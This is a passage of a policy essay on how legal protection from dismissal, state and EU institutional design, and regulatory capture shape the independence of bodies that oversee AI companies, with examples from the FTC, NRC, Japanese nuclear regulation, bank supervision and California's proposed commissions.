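The third option has some support in the *Slaughter* opinion, which says Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Before the ruling, Point of Order's *An Outline of Congress’s Interest in the Slaughter Case* (2025) argued that if the FTC held too much executive power, the remedy was to remove that power and keep the protection from dismissal. Congress could apply this to AI by creating an investigator that only makes recommendations, like the National Transportation Safety Board. But nobody knows how far this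 would work. The Supreme Court counted investigating companies for violations among the FTC's executive powers. Trump also dismissed a member of the transportation board, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal appeals court was considering dismissals at two obscure boards. Its decision may help show which agencies Congress can still protect.

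Private auditors raise a different constitutional problem, because a private body may not make the government's decisions. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the federal regulator kept the final decision. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would probably pass this test, since they would refer an imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary, who would decide whether to act. But the president could dismiss the Secretary over that decision.

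Congress could also make a commission harder to control without protecting its members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to vote in favour, before an agency can act. Suppose an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to halt a model, so at least one member of the other party would have to agree. The president could dismiss both of them and leave their seats empty, but the commission would then have too few votes to halt any model. That would prevent him from using it against a company he disliked, but would also leave it unable to stop a careless developer. After Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for most of the year.

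Civil servants who do the inspections may need protection as much as their leaders. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the breadth of the *Slaughter* opinion could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, although other precedents protect them. Lower courts have resisted going that far, though higher courts may disagree. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that civil service law takes power from the president, saying that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge challenge the firing (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

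### States have more room

*Slaughter* interprets the federal Constitution's article on the president and does not govern how states organise their own governments. Zasloff (2004) argues that federal precedents on the separation of powers do not apply to California's constitution, and that the state's courts should mostly accept whatever division of authority the governor and legislature agree on. State rules differ widely. As of March 2020, 26 state constitutions gave the governor power to remove officials, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive control of agencies* (2020).

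Legislative leaders in California appoint two-thirds of the voting members of the state's Coastal Commission, which can refuse permission to build near the shore. Congress could not set up a federal regulator this way. The state's supreme court upheld the arrangement in 2005, after legislators had given their appointees fixed terms and so given up the power to dismiss them at will. A state AI commission could use the same design. The main legal risk would be that Congress could override state AI law altogether, as the FRONTIER Act would partly do.

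### Inspectors general, nuclear safety and the FTC

The US government has inspectors general who investigate waste and misconduct inside its agencies. A president can dismiss one for almost any reason, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them with immediate effect, citing "changing priorities". Eight sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had obviously broken the law. She refused to reinstate them, partly because he could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later.

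The notice rule was meant to make dismissals embarrassing, but it had little effect on a president willing to break it openly. Dismissals can also discourage other inspectors from reporting bad news. In February 2025 the White House fired Paul Martin, the inspector general for the US foreign aid agency, a day after his office warned that staff cuts had made it hard to track $8.2 billion in unspent aid. The White House gave no reason, so the timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the warning led to his dismissal.

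The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a common model for AI regulation because it licenses reactors before they operate, has had stronger formal protection. But in February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their important draft rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. In June he fired one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired it under President Biden. Another commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told a Senate committee in September that the administration could fire him any day for reasons unknown.

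Some of these changes had wide support, as many people in both parties thought the NRC was too slow, and Congress had passed a law in 2024 to speed up its work. Faster decisions can also be just as careful. But E&E News reported in July 2025 that an administration representative had told NRC officials to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the energy or defence departments had already tested. Reactor accidents are so rare that any loss of safety might go unnoticed for decades, and the same could happen with AI licensing.

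A president's priorities can affect the FTC's AI cases. In 2024 the agency barred the company Rytr from selling an AI tool that could write fake customer reviews. Under Trump's AI plan of July 2025, the agency was to review such orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. By then, the dismissals had left it with only Republican commissioners, and in December they cancelled the Rytr order, citing the plan. They may have opposed the order anyway, since both Republicans on the commission in 2024 had voted against the original case.

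Presidential control could also make the FTC too aggressive towards a company or group that the president dislikes. In 2025 the agency demanded documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had published research critical of X, then owned by Trump's ally Elon Musk. A federal judge blocked the demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. A day earlier, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the White House Accord with Trump. The FTC can compel documents and sue, so it could learn a great deal from the investigation. But after *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss commissioners for being too aggressive or too lenient. A company under investigation therefore has a reason to seek his favour as well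 as to fix its safety problems.

### Complete independence in Europe, except for AI

European courts have taken the opposite approach to data protection. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken EU law by letting state governments supervise the authorities that enforce privacy rules against companies. Germany argued that the authorities needed to be independent only of the companies. The court ruled that the authorities needed "complete independence", and that even the risk of political influence was too much. A state government might, for example, go easy on a company that mattered to the local economy.

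In 2012 the court also ruled against Austria, where the data protection authority's managing member and staff worked for the Federal Chancellery and the chancellor could demand information about the authority's work at any time. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary, which had ended its data protection supervisor's six-year term early by abolishing his post in a reorganisation, so a government can't get rid of an inconvenient supervisor that way.

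The AI Office would fail these tests. It is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, its staff follow the Commission's instructions, and the Commission makes the final decision on fines. The Commission also has interests in trade and in Europe's own AI industry, which create the kind of conflict that worried the judges in the German case. But EU law requires complete independence for the authorities that supervise data protection, not for those that supervise AI models.

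Trade has already affected a similar case. In September 2025 the Commission was ready to fine Google over its advertising business, but the EU's trade commissioner intervened, delaying the fine while Europe waited for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, and Trump immediately threatened a trade investigation. That December the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital laws, from entering the country. The Google case shows that the Commission can act against a powerful American company despite such threats, but also that officials outside the enforcement team can decide when it acts.

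It is hard to tell whether trade has made the AI Office more cautious, because its powers are new and its evaluation unit is small. The Commission has a stronger legal position than a national ministry, because EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government.

The EU could move the AI Office into a separate agency, but this would be legally awkward. Since a ruling in 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions can give to bodies that the treaties did not create. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises and fines credit rating agencies, works within these limits because the law defines its powers precisely. An AI agency with similarly defined powers could too, but it would lose much of the flexibility that Wills considers the main advantage of supervision.

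### How industry captures a regulator

An overseer free of government may still come to serve the companies it watches. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. As in electricity rate cases, companies have far more at stake than any one member of the public, so they spend more on influence. An industry may seek benefits such as subsidies and rules that keep out new competitors. As evidence, Stigler compared state limits on truck weights in the 1930s and found they tended to be tighter where trucks threatened the railways' shorter routes.

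Stigler's theory explains why companies seek influence better than it shows how often they succeed. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars often assume capture whenever a rule suits an industry. They ask for evidence that policy moved away from a defined public interest and that the industry intended and caused the change. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, so a regulator can be weak on one subject and effective on others.

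Japan's nuclear regulator before the 2011 Fukushima disaster comes close to meeting that standard. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and ministry officials often took jobs with power companies when they retired. In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all electricity at the plant. TEPCO did not prepare for this, and the regulator did not require it to. The commission also found that in the 1990s a second government body had asked power companies to draft the reasons why plants need not prepare for a long power cut.

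Japan replaced the agency in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent and can dismiss them only for reasons set out in law. The government also largely stopped the authority's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new authority has been much stricter. By the end of 2025, only 14 of Japan's 54 pre-disaster reactors had restarted, and in 2024 the authority refused to let one restart because an active fault might run beneath it.

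The reform was only one reason reactors stayed closed. The disaster had turned many voters against nuclear power, and courts and local governments also blocked restarts. Legal independence did not end the authority's contact with officials who promote the industry. In 2022 it emerged that its staff had met privately with the industry ministry to discuss letting reactors run longer, before the commissioners had discussed the subject.

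US banking allows a more direct comparison because two overseers examine the same companies. State and federal supervisors usually take turns examining state-chartered banks on a preset schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) and found that federal supervisors downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors then partly reversed the downgrades. Banks failed more often in states where the gap between state and federal ratings was larger, which suggests state supervisors were too lenient.

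Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap in leniency between state and federal bank supervisors was related to how much weight each gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to the state agency's resources. They did not find that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. California could also be tempted to be lenient with AI companies, because they employ many people there and pay a lot of tax. A ban on regulators taking industry jobs would not remove that temptation, but a second overseer from outside the state might. State and federal bank supervisors take turns examining banks, so each can see when the other has been lenient.

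### Lobbying and job moves in AI

AI companies have quickly become more active in politics. OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending, counted 648 organisations lobbying the US federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 a year earlier. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period. Leading the Future, a political group, said it raised far more than that in 2025, $125 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers include Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

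AI companies disagree about regulation, which makes capture harder than in Stigler's simplest case. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safety rules. Legislators therefore hear more than one expert account of what a rule would do, although these accounts come from companies that the rule would affect.

Lobbyists may have more influence by supplying information than by offering money. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies shaping which problems officials work on, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly that this would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews record what informed people suspect and can't establish how often it happens, but the worry fits a field where officials rely on developers to explain what the models can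 do.

People also move between developers and the bodies that test their models. Paul Christiano, who once led a safety research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before becoming the UK institute's chief technology officer. These moves don't show that anyone favoured a former or future employer, and the institutes could hardly have found enough experts without hiring people who had worked for developers.

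The prospect of a job in industry does not always make officials lenient. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms that defend companies had, overall, pursued their cases more aggressively than colleagues who stayed, probably because winning showed off their skill. The pattern did not hold for everyone, and lawyers in the SEC's Washington office may have gone easier on companies. An AI evaluator could likewise impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw, but a reputation for publishing embarrassing findings might put employers off. A waiting period before joining a company the evaluator has assessed would reduce the risk of leniency, though it would also make the job less attractive.

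### Does independence in law lead to independence in practice?

In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop compared regulators across countries and industries to test whether those with more legal independence are also more independent in practice. They used rules on matters such as appointment, dismissal and budget to score each agency's legal independence, and turnover among its leaders to judge its actual independence. Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, but turnover is an imperfect measure because a leader who always does what ministers want may also stay in office for years.

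Martino Maggetti was more cautious in *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), which found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. He studied 16 regulators in western Europe and asked people who knew them how much influence politicians and companies had. An agency's age mattered, as did its membership of networks with foreign regulators and the number of politicians who would have to agree to change its powers.

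The two findings are compatible, because legal protection can make independence more likely on average even if some protected agencies give in and some unprotected ones do not. Maggetti's other factors are discouraging for AI, because any new regulator will be young and have little reputation to defend. It could join a network more quickly than it could build a reputation. The national AI institutes already share testing methods, and an institute that dropped a test under pressure would have to explain why to foreign colleagues who still ran it.

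Protecting regulators from dismissal can also give politicians more reason to appoint loyal ones. In a 2016 study of more than 700 senior appointments at regulators in 16 western European countries, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik found that governments were more likely to choose people with ties to their own parties when the agency had more legal independence. Legislators can counter this by splitting the power to appoint an agency's members and staggering the members' terms, so that no single government fills every seat.

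### Two commissions for California

Earlier drafts of California's SB 813 would have created a commission to oversee the private auditors that the law now calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). Legislators later gave the work to an existing agency under the governor, who can dismiss its head.

An existing agency is cheaper and can start sooner. Control by the governor does not always weaken oversight. Newsom used an executive order to speed up the agency's work on IVOs, which he could not have done with a fully independent commission. But a later governor who wanted to please AI companies could use the same control to slow the work or to designate auditors the companies prefer.

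The proposed California AI Safety Commission would oversee AI developers. If voters created it by ballot measure, state legislators could not change that law without voters' approval, unless the measure itself allowed it. A company would therefore find it harder to persuade legislators to abolish the commission or take away its powers than if an ordinary law had created it. Mistakes in the measure would be just as hard to correct, which is a serious drawback because AI changes so quickly.

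California voters, for example, created a state privacy agency by ballot measure in 2020 and guaranteed it at least $10 million a year. The governor appoints two of its five board members, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one each. Whoever appointed a member can remove that member at any time.

In 2025 the agency was writing rules for companies that use automated systems to make important decisions about people. Business groups and some legislators objected to the early drafts, and in April Newsom wrote to warn the agency that they went too far. In May the board narrowed the rules considerably and removed their references to AI. Some members may have been persuaded that the drafts exceeded what voters had authorised, or that they would cost businesses too much. The agency still took account of objections from the governor and industry, despite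 its guaranteed budget and mandate from voters, and any of the officials who chose its board could have replaced their appointees if it had refused to narrow the rules.
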